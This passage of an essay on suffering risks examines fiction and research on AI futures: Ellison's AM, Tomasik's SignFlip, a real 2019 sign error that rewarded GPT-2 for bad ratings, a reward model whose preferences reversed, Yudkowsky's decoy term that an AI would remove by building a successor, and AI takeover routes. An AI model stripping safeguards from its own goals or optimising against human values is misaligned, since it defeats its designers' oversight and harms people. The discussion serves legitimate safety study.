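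AM is nearest to the last of these possibilities. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala said that a faulty process for learning values might produce an AI that held creating suffering as "an active value". AM differs from such an AI because its cruelty came from a grudge against people rather than from learning their cruelty. Sotala agreed with the interviewer, Lucas Perry, that a superintelligence was unlikely to cause astronomical suffering out of malevolence. He was more concerned about incentives, and noted that evolution had produced vast suffering without any agent.

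### Five victims

The early definition of an s-risk doesn't require any particular motive, so AM's malice doesn't disqualify it. The suffering is as severe as Ellison could make it, but its scale is too small to meet the definition.

AM torments five people for 109 years each, which makes 545 years of torment, and Ted's later centuries bring the total to perhaps a thousand. On the rough estimate used for Greta's copies, all human experience so far comes to about three trillion years. If only one per cent of that was severe suffering, AM's captives would have to suffer thirty million times as intensely to match it, even with animals left out. At ordinary intensity, Ted would have to suffer for thirty billion years to match it, several times longer than the Sun will last.

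Ted's altered sense of time complicates even this small total. He says he takes months to form the thought "now". If his whole mind runs that slowly, at one thought every six months, he has 600 thoughts in three centuries, which would take ten minutes at one thought a second. On the view that Tomasik and Stafforini shared, he would have suffered for ten minutes. On Mogensen's view, the three centuries could count in full. AM slows Ted's mind down, whereas Matt speeds Greta's up, so the two views disagree about which treatment is worse.

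The three outcome types in Sotala and Gloor give an odd result for AM's world. A net suffering outcome requires only that unhappy people outnumber happy ones at some point in time, so AM's world, where all five people are unhappy, qualifies. It also belongs in the corner of their grid marked "global hellscape", since everyone alive is in torment, and it is clearly an existential catastrophe. But it isn't an astronomical suffering outcome, and it doesn't meet their definition of an s-risk. They presumably assumed a large population when they defined the other two types.

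The small number of victims is also essential to the plot. AM has only five humans and can't make more, so killing them thwarts it. If the captives were software, AM could restore them from a backup and run a billion copies of each. S-risks become possible in these scenarios because minds take few resources to create, whereas Ellison's machine is desperate to keep the few it has. AM's hatred is also directed at the species that built it, and creating new minds on distant planets would do little to punish that species.

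### SignFlip

The research idea closest to AM's world involves no hatred. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes "near misses", in which people almost succeed in giving an AI human values and the remaining error makes the result terrible. His starkest example is a toy case called SignFlip. In it, humanity has one consistent set of values, a function V scores every possible future by those values, and an AI contains V exactly. Its makers tell it to maximise V. Then a cosmic ray hits the computer and changes a plus to a minus, so the AI maximises −V and thus minimises V. It spreads to every galaxy within reach and fills them with torment, death and whatever else people consider evil.

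People living under this AI might find it hard to distinguish from AM, but it does not hate them. It also needs a complete and accurate account of what people care about, which a paperclip maximiser lacks. The outcome gets worse as its makers get better at describing their values. Tomasik gives the example of someone who persuades others that insects matter. If the sign then flips, that person has made a future with astronomical numbers of tormented ants more likely.

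The suffering in SignFlip would be optimised, meaning that the whole process would aim to produce it. Tomasik compares it with another near miss, MisconfiguredMinds, in which people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets the creatures' brains slightly wrong and they live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik finds this terrifying too, but expects the suffering to be far less dense, since the AI isn't trying to cause it.

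Tomasik doesn't take the cosmic ray very seriously, because computer memory can correct such errors. He worries slightly more about people misplacing a minus sign, though independent teams and routine checks could catch many of those mistakes. He also gives the example of Charles Delavan, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, who in 2016 looked at an email that hackers had sent to the campaign's chairman. Delavan meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account. A correct reply or a meaningless one would have done no harm.

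### A one-in-a-million threshold

Tomasik uses SignFlip to question whether people who want less suffering should try to build that concern into an AI. Let the greatest possible amount of suffering in the future be 1, and suppose the future will contain a millionth of that by default. An AI that opposes suffering and works perfectly can remove only that millionth, but if its sign flips, it raises the total to 1. If the probability of a flip is *p*, expected suffering is *p*, compared with 0.000001 if nobody builds in the concern. Building it in therefore increases expected suffering whenever *p* is greater than one in a million. At one in 100,000, it multiplies expected suffering by ten. The threshold is lower if the AI works imperfectly, falling to about one in two million if the AI would remove only half of the default suffering.

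The same problem hardly arises for things that people want more of. Most futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number that could exist, so an AI trying to minimise paperclips would have little to destroy. Suffering is also rare compared with its possible maximum, but the people concerned about it want less of it, so there is little room for improvement and enormous room for things to get worse.

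The figure of a millionth is an illustration. If the default future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The calculation also leaves out happiness. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Carl Shulman that assumes the best experiences a given amount of energy can produce are as good as the worst are bad. On that assumption, a classical utilitarian might score the AI at +1 if it works and −1 if it flips, and should prefer it to a nearly empty future unless a flip is more likely than not. This difference in values alone moves the threshold from one in a million to one in two.

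Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does harm overall. He suspects that such concern is quite positive, at least among people who might research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI. He also does not find it obvious that near misses are worse than other failures, because an AI with roughly human values might avoid creating minds in the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no values against doing so.

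Tomasik also compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero both when the tax rate is zero and when it is so high that nobody works. There is almost no risk of a near miss if nobody is trying to give AI human values, and none if research on how to do so is perfect. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it, depending on whether the field has passed the peak. Tomasik suggests that people worried about near misses work on avoiding them directly, rather than try to speed up or slow down the field.

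### A sign error in practice

A small version of SignFlip happened in 2019. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to train an early language model to write in styles that workers preferred when they compared samples of text. Put simply, the training maximised *r* − β*K*, where *r* is the predicted human rating, *K* measures how far the model has drifted from ordinary language, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Reversing the whole expression would have rewarded drift as well as bad ratings, and would usually have produced gibberish. But a programmer's change reversed the signs of the rating and the penalty in such a way that the model was rewarded for bad ratings while still writing fluent English.

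The workers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the accompanying paper, calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". As in SignFlip, the human guidance about what to avoid ended up determining what was produced.

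A more recent experiment shows that such a reversal can happen without a misplaced minus sign. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) took a reward model, which scores another AI's answers during training, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of answers with the harmful one marked as better. All the pairs came from one subject area, yet the model's preferences reversed in seven others. This makes it more plausible that a system that has learned what people like is close to one that prefers the opposite. Neither case involved an AI with the power or the knowledge to minimise human values.

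In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, readers argued over how much the OpenAI incident should worry anyone. One estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended goal would kill everyone before people noticed. This reader reasoned that such a system would probably fail to learn anything, and its makers would turn it off, as OpenAI did. After hearing the argument, another reader lowered their estimate for a catastrophe of this sort from about one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000.

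By Tomasik's illustrative numbers, one in 30,000 would be more than thirty times the threshold, while the lower estimate would be below it. But the lower estimate is for extinction, and SignFlip also requires an AI that understands human values almost perfectly and has only its sign wrong. The commenter who gave that estimate added that it would have been smaller if very small probabilities were easier to trust. The estimates are too far apart to settle whether the threshold has been passed, but checking for sign errors seems worthwhile because it takes little effort whichever estimate is right.

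### Keeping AI away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes a more fundamental safeguard. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that designers should keep AI systems far enough from any such design that no single mistake could lead to it. An AI that maximises V fails this test because flipping one sign would make it minimise V.

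Yudkowsky first considers having designers add a decoy term, W, to the AI's goals. W would make the worst possible event the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless number on it. If the sign of the AI's goals flipped, it would fill the universe with such paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would have a reason to remove W. Nobody would have a reason to write the number except that W makes the AI avoid it, so the AI could prevent the event by building a successor without W. A better decoy might be a harmless event that will happen occasionally anyway, with a penalty small enough that the AI doesn't spend all its effort preventing it.

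His deeper solution is never to give an early AI a full account of human values, and above all to leave out what people consider worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators hadn't approved. People who labelled examples for it could label death and everything worse simply as "bad". If its goal were then reversed, it might kill everyone, but it wouldn't have the information to find anything worse. A rival also couldn't use the worst outcomes to threaten the AI, because it wouldn't distinguish them from death.

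In a technical discussion of AI design, Yudkowsky writes that an "I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream" scenario, named after Ellison's story, requires an AI that specifically wants or identifies very bad outcomes. Most simple goals would merely lead an AI to kill everyone, so these outcomes are a much smaller target and should be easier to stay away from. He uses the title as shorthand for a region of possible designs, and his argument doesn't involve AM's hatred. Sotala and Gloor also recommend designing AI to stay away from such outcomes, but their paper doesn't connect this remedy with Ellison. The paper and the last edit to Yudkowsky's page both date from December 2017, so the reference to the story may not have been there when they read the page.

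They also suggest giving an AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. They warn against using the reduction of suffering as the fallback, because other superintelligences could then create suffering to coerce the AI.

Yudkowsky's remedy has a drawback, which a reader points out in a comment on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of the page. An AI that can't tell death from something worse would have no reason to choose extinction over a universe of torment if it had to pick one, and it wouldn't help a dying patient who begged for an end to the pain. How much this matters depends on how often an AI would face such choices.

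Another commenter on Arbital doubts that the separation is possible for a system that learns what people value. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the system has to compare that with being in pain, so it also learns what people dislike. OpenAI's workers only picked the best of four samples, and that was enough to teach the model what they liked least.

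## Virtual hells and the child of Omelas

Writers and readers of the s-risk literature used fiction for two purposes. Stories like Greta's and AM's depicted a future that might come about, as did stories about digital hells, which are simulated places built to punish or torment the minds in them. Such stories are useful only if something like what they depict could happen. Other stories, like Ursula Le Guin's about the city of Omelas, tested a moral principle by describing a situation and leaving readers to decide whether they could accept it. This kind of test can work even if the situation is impossible.

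### Hells built as punishment

Sotala and Gloor cite one story with hell in its title, Ryding's "Yes, Jolonah, There Is A Hell", from Orion's Arm, a website where volunteers write about a shared imaginary future. Without describing its plot, Sotala and Gloor present it as a depiction of a society that keeps "criminals and other undesirables" alive indefinitely and tortures them forever. They claim only that advanced technology would make such punishment possible and that some future society might want it. As the phrase "other undesirables" shows, the danger extends beyond criminals, because a state that can punish people forever also decides whom to punish.

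Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) explores in much more depth why anyone would build such a place. In a review that shares the novel's title, Hibbert (2012) explains that many of its societies have a religion that includes a hell. Once their people began moving into simulations, many of these societies built simulated hells and sentenced people to spend time there. According to Brody's *SURFACE DETAILS by Iain M. Banks* (2011), opponents of the hells think it uncivilised to inflict perpetual torment, while supporters think people will behave badly unless they have a hell to fear. The two sides fight a virtual war over this. According to Sci-Fi Bloggers' *Surface Detail*, the opponents may shut the hells down if they win but must let them continue if they lose.

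People wished to see sinners suffer long before computers existed. Physics Today's *Computing hell* connects Banks's novel with Denis the Carthusian, a fifteenth-century theologian who told his readers to keep picturing a naked man in a glowing stove "who will never be released from such pain". Denis could only ask readers to imagine this pain, whereas engineers in the novel can record a person's mind and make it suffer in a virtual hell.

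Deterrence, the reason the novel's supporters of hell give, is a weak reason to build a real hell, because people only have to believe that it exists. A government could broadcast convincing footage of a hell with nobody in it. Retribution is a stronger reason, because officials who want the guilty to suffer would know that an empty hell did not achieve this. The police in "White Christmas" also seem to want retribution when they leave Joe's copy in the cabin.

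Even a hell for a tiny minority could be an s-risk if nobody ever left. On the rough estimate used for Greta's copies, all human experience so far adds up to about three trillion years. If a civilisation of a trillion people condemned one person in a million, a million people would be in hell, and their combined time there would exceed that total after three million years.

Sotala and Gloor think a well-designed superintelligence could prevent almost any such outcome if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world order. *Surface Detail* is set in a galaxy without one. Its characters include what Gizmodo's *In Iain M. Banks' Surface Detail, a real war over virtual Hells* calls "hyperintelligent AI Minds", but the societies that reject hells have no authority over those that run them. A singleton that believed in eternal punishment would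 be worse than having none, because nobody would be strong enough to fight a war against it.

The novel came up in June 2017, when readers of the forum LessWrong discussed Daniel's talk. One pointed out that Tomasik had outlined many of the same ideas in 2011, and another replied that Banks had published a novel about virtual hells in 2010. The second reader was talking about who came first and made no claim about how likely such hells were. The dates are right, but Banks's hells exist to make people suffer, while the suffering in Tomasik's scenarios is almost always a by-product.

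No FRI author appears to have used *Surface Detail*. None of the founding texts mentions it, and Sotala and Gloor cite five works of fiction but nothing by Banks. This is a little surprising, because the novel fits their worry about endless punishment better than Ellison's story does. Banks's torturers are whole societies that act on their beliefs about justice and have the technology to punish people on a large scale.

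### Maximised and merely vast suffering

Readers in the same discussion also brought up *Unsong*, a novel that the blogger Scott Alexander published online in instalments. (Sotala and Gloor cite an essay by Alexander about destructive competition, but not the novel.) In *Unsong*, Hell is a real place ruled by Thamiel. The chapter *Interlude ג* is about a fictional version of the philosopher Peter Singer, who founds effective altruism and urges people to feed the poor and cure tropical diseases. He later declares all of this useless. He argues that billions of people are suffering unbearable pain in Hell for eternity, which outweighs every problem on Earth, so he ends each speech by saying that Hell must be destroyed. In 2018, the blog Qualia Computing reprinted the passage in a post titled *Hell Must Be Destroyed*.

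The reader who mentioned this plot credited Alexander with seeing the importance of s-risks before everyone else. But the fictional Singer has an easier case to make. He knows that Hell exists, so he doesn't have to estimate its probability, and the suffering there is infinite, so it outweighs any finite problem. A digital hell would stop when its energy ran out, so its suffering would be finite. In a calculation of expected suffering, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would count for a billionth as much as a certainty.

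Another chapter, *Interlude י* of Alexander's *Unsong*, shows Hell through a television programme filmed inside it. The demons fit the torment to each victim, searching a database of everyone who has ever lived to find the cage-mates that person will like least. Every few years they stage a false escape so that captives keep hoping. Minds there don't break or get used to the pain. The worst sinners, however, live in villas, served by slaves chosen from the people who hate them most. One demon explains that this gives anyone who expects to be damned a reason to sin as much as possible. Banks's societies, by contrast, say they punish the guilty to reduce wrongdoing.

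A newcomer to the subject asked on LessWrong whether s-risks were basically hellscapes of unimaginable suffering. Another reader replied that s-risks could be much less elaborate and suggested replacing Thamiel with an "immortal Pol Pot with space travel". Pol Pot led the Khmer Rouge, whose rule killed well over a million Cambodians through execution, hunger and overwork in the late 1970s.

The reader distinguished between maximised suffering and suffering that is only vast. A tyrant who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible in every unit of space and time would need a detailed understanding of what people value. An AI would need the same understanding to give people a good life, which is why Tomasik's SignFlip goes so badly wrong. But a tyrant could cause an astronomical amount of suffering just by filling a great deal of space with people in bad conditions and preventing them from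 leaving.

The dictator is less skilled at torment than Thamiel but could cause as much suffering by holding more captives. If Thamiel held a billion captives and made each life a thousand times as bad as life under the dictator, the dictator would need a trillion captives to match the total. By one estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, which is far more than a trillion.

Economic competition might cause vast suffering even without a tyrant. Sotala and Gloor quote a scene from the nonfiction book *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom asks the reader to imagine running up a steep treadmill, with no break until death, more than 49 years away. Bostrom was considering a world in which most minds are emulations that work constantly. If anxious or unhappy minds turned out to be the most productive, competition could fill the world with them. Robin Hanson expects such emulations to be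 generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the LessWrong discussion, thought that even people who care only about suffering should ignore everything except optimised suffering. Whether he is right depends on how much worse optimised suffering is than ordinary misery per unit of energy. Suppose some quantity of energy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going into optimised suffering and otherwise goes into ordinary misery. If optimised suffering is a million times as bad, it accounts for about a thousand times as much expected suffering as ordinary misery does, but if it is only ten times as bad, it accounts for about a hundredth as much. Nobody knows the true ratio, so the dictator remains a serious worry.

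### The bargain in Omelas

Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a city whose people are very happy. Their happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room, hungry and alone, and it would end if anyone showed the child kindness. Everyone in Omelas learns about the child while growing up. Most people come to accept the arrangement, but a few leave the city and never return. The story is about whether the bargain is acceptable, so it doesn't matter that no real city could work like this.

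In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare Omelas to futures with vast happiness and "possibly also some serious suffering". They use the story only to describe this mixture and don't say whether anyone should accept it.

The comparison is loose, and Althaus and Gloor qualify it with the word "somewhat". The child's misery makes the city's happiness possible, but suffering in a mostly happy galaxy might serve no purpose, in which case everyone could agree to remove it. Omelas is closer to the choice they describe as buying lottery tickets. People who help humanity survive can't choose which future will follow, so they can't have the chance of great happiness without some risk of great suffering.

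Sotala and Gloor use the story for a moral claim, that happiness cannot counterbalance torture-level suffering. They list it with other expressions of the same intuition, such as David Pearce's statement that no amount of happiness can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Their aim is to show that many people would want to prevent s-risks, and they deliberately leave out intuitions that point the other way. They don't turn the story into an argument, but it could go like this:

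1. The citizens of Omelas do wrong by keeping the child in misery for the sake of their own happiness.
2. They would still do wrong if the city had a million times as many citizens, all equally happy.
3. What makes it wrong is how severely the child suffers.
4. Therefore, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering that severe.
5. Some futures in which humanity settles space would contain such suffering.
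6. Therefore, those futures are worse than an empty universe, however happy most of their inhabitants are.

Many readers will agree that the citizens do wrong but may not think Omelas is worse than no city at all. The people who walk away refuse to benefit from the bargain, but they don't try to destroy the city, and their leaving doesn't help the child. Someone could leave in disgust and still think it would be a tragedy if a plague killed everyone there. The conclusion about an empty universe requires the much stronger judgement that it would be better if Omelas had never existed.

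The claim that numbers make no difference raises the problem of where to draw the line. Suppose enough happiness can make up for a toothache but not for torture. A long series of pains, each only slightly worse than the one before, connects the two. Somewhere in the series there must be a pain that happiness can outweigh even if a million people have it, followed by a barely worse one that no happiness can outweigh even if only one person has it. Defenders of the argument might draw the line where pain becomes unbearable, but that point is also hard to locate.

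Ordinary behaviour is further evidence against an absolute limit. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, pointed out on LessWrong that people accept pain and the risk of pain all the time to get things they enjoy. Anyone who drives to a party takes a small chance of burning to death in a crash. If no pleasure could make up for that agony, the party would not seem worth even a tiny risk of it. A defender of the limit can reply that drivers take this risk for themselves, whereas the child suffers for other people's benefit.

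That reply makes it less clear that the bargain is wrong because the suffering is so severe. The citizens imprison an innocent child who never agreed to it, and someone who believes in rights can condemn them without deciding whether happiness outweighs pain. In a variant that isolates the suffering, nobody has wronged the child, who instead has an incurable illness that is just as painful and does nobody else any good. Few people would then wish that the city had never existed. Much of the story's force therefore seems to come from the injustice, which is absent from futures in which the suffering is nobody's fault and benefits no one.

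### The utilitarian reply and the cost of pleasure

A classical utilitarian rejects the claim about numbers. Sotala and Gloor explain that on this view, 10²⁰ happy lives are as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad. If Omelas has 100,000 happy citizens, the child's life would have to be 100,000 times as bad as each of theirs is good for the total to fall to zero. A utilitarian would free the child if the city could stay happy, but would otherwise keep the bargain.

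The utilitarian can also explain why this seems monstrous. Readers picture one child in detail and the citizens as a crowd, and a crowd a million times larger is no more vivid to them. The real world contains children in comparable misery, so anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering has to conclude that the world is worse than an empty one. Some people accept that conclusion, but it is far more radical than disapproving of Omelas.

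For a utilitarian, the value of the future depends on how much pleasure and pain it contains. Shulman addressed this in a March 2012 blog post, "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?" According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the post introduced the word "hedonium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Shulman called the equivalent for pain "dolorium".

Shulman by default expects hedonium to produce as much pleasure per joule of energy as dolorium produces pain, because he sees no reason for physics to favour either. If so, the balance is positive whenever a civilisation spends more energy on hedonium than on dolorium. Optimised matter could produce so much feeling that it would dominate the total, so even a slight tendency towards benevolence could make the future good on balance.

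This calculation can favour a civilisation that runs digital hells. Suppose a civilisation spends 1 per cent of its energy on hedonium and 0.1 per cent on hells that produce suffering as efficiently as dolorium. If *H* equals *D*, it contains ten times as much pleasure as pain, and a classical utilitarian would prefer it to an empty universe, even though its hells could cause far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Sotala and Gloor likewise think Shulman's argument makes it less likely that suffering will outweigh happiness overall. They add that the possibility of optimised suffering, which someone might create for extortion, makes astronomical suffering more likely.

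Human experience seems to count against Shulman, since torturing someone is much easier than giving them lasting bliss. He replied on LessWrong that evolution produced this difference. Animals look for easy ways to get pleasure, so natural selection favoured brains that make shortcuts less rewarding, through boredom, fullness and resistance to drugs. Pain needed no such protection because animals don't look for easy ways to get it. An engineer with full control over a digital mind could remove the limits on pleasure.

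Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim that *H* equals *D* is meaningful. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Someone could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but these names would not help without an account of what each unit was. One proposal defines a unit as the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a mind can notice. Knutsson replies that a machine designed to produce as many of these differences as possible might not seem to be suffering very severely.

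He also notes that *H* and *D* measure only the energy for running the hardware. Machines for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to build. A LessWrong reader raised a related worry about human values, that pain is enough to make a life terrible but a good life takes much more than pleasure. Another replied that the extra ingredients might be complicated without using much more energy. If so, the difference would affect how hard a good future is to design more than how good it could eventually be.

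Even if Shulman is right about energy, his argument doesn't solve the problem of Omelas. His claim is about total amounts, and Knutsson points out that the totals could be equal even if pain can be far more intense than pleasure. The hardware could produce a larger number of mild pleasures to make up the difference. Someone who thinks nothing can outweigh the child's agony has no reason to change their mind if pleasure takes little energy to produce.

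On some views, pain has no opposite. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes an Epicurean position on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If so, a perfectly contented mind would already be as well off as it could be, and hedonium would add nothing.

Gloor told LessWrong readers that he did not find the point about energy convincing at all. But he thought that, for people who did, preventing extinction was probably still more important than preventing s-risks, because more futures would be optimised for good outcomes than for bad ones.

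## Whether a story can be evidence about the future

How much effort s-risks deserve depends partly on how likely they are. A vivid story can change a reader's estimate of that likelihood without containing any information about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own fiction Sotala and Gloor later cited, gave the best-known warning against this mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that whenever he brought up advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He thought they were treating invented events as data.

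### The case against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky starts by pointing out that storytellers have to entertain, and that some likely futures are dull to watch. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning or a successor, although this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots.

Even a writer who corrected for this could not turn a story into a forecast, because a forecast spreads probability over many outcomes and a story has to pick one. Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with a hero who boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword (30 per cent probability), a crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus (45 per cent). A real novelist chooses the sword and moves on, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely. A plot with twenty independent details, each with an even chance of being right,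 has about a one-in-a-million chance of coming true. Yet extra detail often makes a story more convincing. Rating a detailed scenario as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it is called the conjunction fallacy.

Yudkowsky also asks what justifies taking an idea seriously. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* starts with odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would bring the odds to one to four, and seven more would bring them to 32 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed to make the idea a serious candidate. A person who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* treats it as a serious candidate without first gathering that evidence.

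Yudkowsky says that viewers treat the *Terminator* films as history from somewhere else, as if AI had already led to nuclear war on another planet. They don't take the films literally, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear attack in the films. He once did this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

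Films also influence what people argue about. A film about a robot war leads them to ask who would win, but Yudkowsky wanted them to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have and how much depends on its starting point. He thought the worst damage was that people who rely on a writer's imagination stop using their own.

One commenter replied that Yudkowsky's own posts rarely contain probability distributions either. The same complaint applies to Daniel's talk, which contains none. But an essayist can at least admit to not knowing what will happen, and readers can check the reasoning.

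### When citing a story is fair

Sotala asked in the comments whether the warning ruled out fiction altogether. His example was *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about an AI whose moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer hadn't considered, and he asked whether someone writing about AI could mention it as one way such a failure might happen. A reader answered that a strictly academic paper should probably leave it out, and that in less formal writing the author should label it as fiction, explain which parts apply and add real evidence. Ten years later, Sotala and Gloor cited AM in an academic paper, though only in a footnote and alongside real cases of cruelty.

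In a comment collected in *All of Anders_Sandberg's Comments + Replies*, Anders Sandberg proposed, as a rule of thumb, that an author should cite a story only if it is directly relevant, there is a valid reason to credit it, and its biasing effects don't stop people from thinking rationally about the argument. In a paper he was writing on machines that copy themselves and destroy civilisations across the galaxy, he credited the idea to Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* stories but didn't discuss them further, because they had little else of use to him.

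He found *Prime Intellect* a harder case. The novel makes an abstract problem easier to understand, but its vividness would also make people overestimate that particular risk. By contrast, when Sandberg gave a talk on the berserkers, some listeners didn't take the danger seriously because it sounded like science fiction. This makes the last part of his rule difficult to apply, since an author may not know which way a story will bias its readers.

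Another commenter defended references to films as "lossy compression", a way of making a file smaller by discarding some of its detail. Asking whether someone has seen *The Matrix* conveys the idea of living in a simulation in a few seconds, but it also brings to mind the film's robots and war, which may be irrelevant. After reading Yudkowsky's essay, this commenter decided to use such references more cautiously.

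Yudkowsky still saw a use for science fiction. He thought people who never read it tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, while someone who has read about a hundred different futures knows that others are possible. But even a hundred novels are a poor sample of possible futures, because writers don't choose their plots at random. Sandberg added that readers remember the successful predictions, such as Arthur C. Clarke's communications satellites, and forget the failures, such as space pirates who navigated with slide rules.

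A story can still prove a point if the point is logical. *SF & AI* (2014) reports that Sandberg liked Isaac Asimov's robot stories as "beautiful demonstrations" that robots following fixed rules will sometimes behave bizarrely. Asimov's First Law, for example, says that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that a robot that took this literally would have to lock everyone in padded cells, because people risk harm when they climb rocks or eat ice cream. Anyone can check this reasoning without believing that such robots exist. One counterexample is enough to show that the rule is unsafe, but not how often real robots will go wrong.

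*From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a recent framework on climate change, makes a similar distinction. It uses "plausibility" to mean how well people can picture a future, arrange it into a story and accept it as something to act on. A future can be plausible in this sense and still be very improbable. Greta's story could make an s-risk more plausible without providing any evidence about its probability.

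One LessWrong reader thought Daniel had ignored the problem. The reader complained of having to scroll a very long way to find out what an s-risk was, and said they had lost interest by then, "mainly because generalizing from fiction is not useful". Tomasik pointed out that the first sentence below the title slide already described s-risks as risks of severe suffering in the far future. Daniel thanked the reader and added a paragraph defining s-risks at the top of the written version, but kept the story.

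The complaint was a little unfair, since Daniel never offers Greta's case as a forecast. Still, defining s-risks first, by their severity and scale, helps readers see Greta's case as a partial illustration. If they meet her before the definition, they may assume that s-risks are about copied people in small white boxes.

### Vivid examples and forgotten ones

Daniel argues that his listeners should distrust their first reaction. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody can recall an example of an unprecedented event, so Daniel concludes that people systematically underestimate how likely such events are unless they are careful.

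But he had just shown his listeners an example, with screenshots. If people judge probability by what comes to mind, and remember films as though they were history, then *Black Mirror* could lead them into the opposite error from the one he was warning about.

Psychological research makes this a reasonable worry. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, a review article, cites studies in which imagining a hypothetical event made people think it more likely to happen. Imagining an event can also make people more confident that it happened in their own past, and some develop detailed false memories of it. Mental images seem to have a particularly strong effect. *Mental Imagery*, a review of clinical research, describes an experiment in which people who pictured unpleasant scenarios became more anxious than people who thought about them in words. People also rate mental images as more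 "real" than verbal thoughts with similar content, and many patients say their images feel real even though they know they aren't. Telling an audience that Greta is fictional may therefore not cancel her effect on them.

A television film provided a larger test. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that many people expected the film to change public attitudes to the arms race. The film also showed millions of people a full-scale nuclear war, which nobody could remember from experience.

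One group of researchers questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial effects on several beliefs and feelings, including estimates of the probability of nuclear war. But many of these effects appeared across the whole sample, not only among viewers. The controversy around the film may have mattered as much as the film itself, so it is hard to say how a single viewing affects judgement.

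The net effect of Greta's story is even harder to predict. It might make some listeners overestimate the danger and lead others to dismiss it as science fiction. Daniel recalls that ten years earlier, people had misrepresented worries about superintelligent AI as worries about *The Terminator*. Only his listeners' estimates of the danger before and after the story could show which effect was stronger.

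The story probably distorts comparisons between s-risks more than it distorts estimates of the total risk. It makes sentient copies of people easy to picture, but not suffering subroutines or "voiceless" artificial minds. A listener could overestimate the danger to future Gretas and still underestimate the risk of the accidents that Daniel found more plausible than deliberate cruelty.

Even if Daniel is right about the bias, that doesn't show how likely s-risks are. Events that will never happen also have no precedents. Knowing that the bias makes people's estimates too low is a reason to raise them, but it doesn't show by how much. If someone's first guess was one in a billion and the bias made it a thousand times too low, the corrected estimate would still be only one in a million.

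### Many routes to a bad outcome

In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor rely on many possible routes to astronomical suffering rather than on any single scenario. They warn of the disjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging that "A or B" is less likely than A alone. Following the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Reid Hastie, they say people underestimate such combinations because they start from the low probability of each event and don't adjust upwards enough. People may also underestimate the probability of each event because it is hard to imagine.

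Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give a total chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, but the total can be much lower if the routes depend on each other. Suppose all ten require an AI with no concern for suffering to take control first, and are otherwise independent. In each row of this table, every route still has a 1 per cent chance overall.

| Chance that such an AI takes control | Chance of each route if it does | Chance of at least one route |
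|---|---|---|
| No shared requirement | – | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

In the 10 per cent row, for example, the total is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In the bottom row, ten routes are no more dangerous than one, because they all happen together or not at all. The total is always at least the chance of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the chances, which here is 10 per cent.

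Dependence is only partly reassuring, however. In the 10 per cent row, the chance of astronomical suffering once the AI has taken control is 65 per cent. Preventing the takeover would block all ten routes at once, so it would then make sense to concentrate on that.

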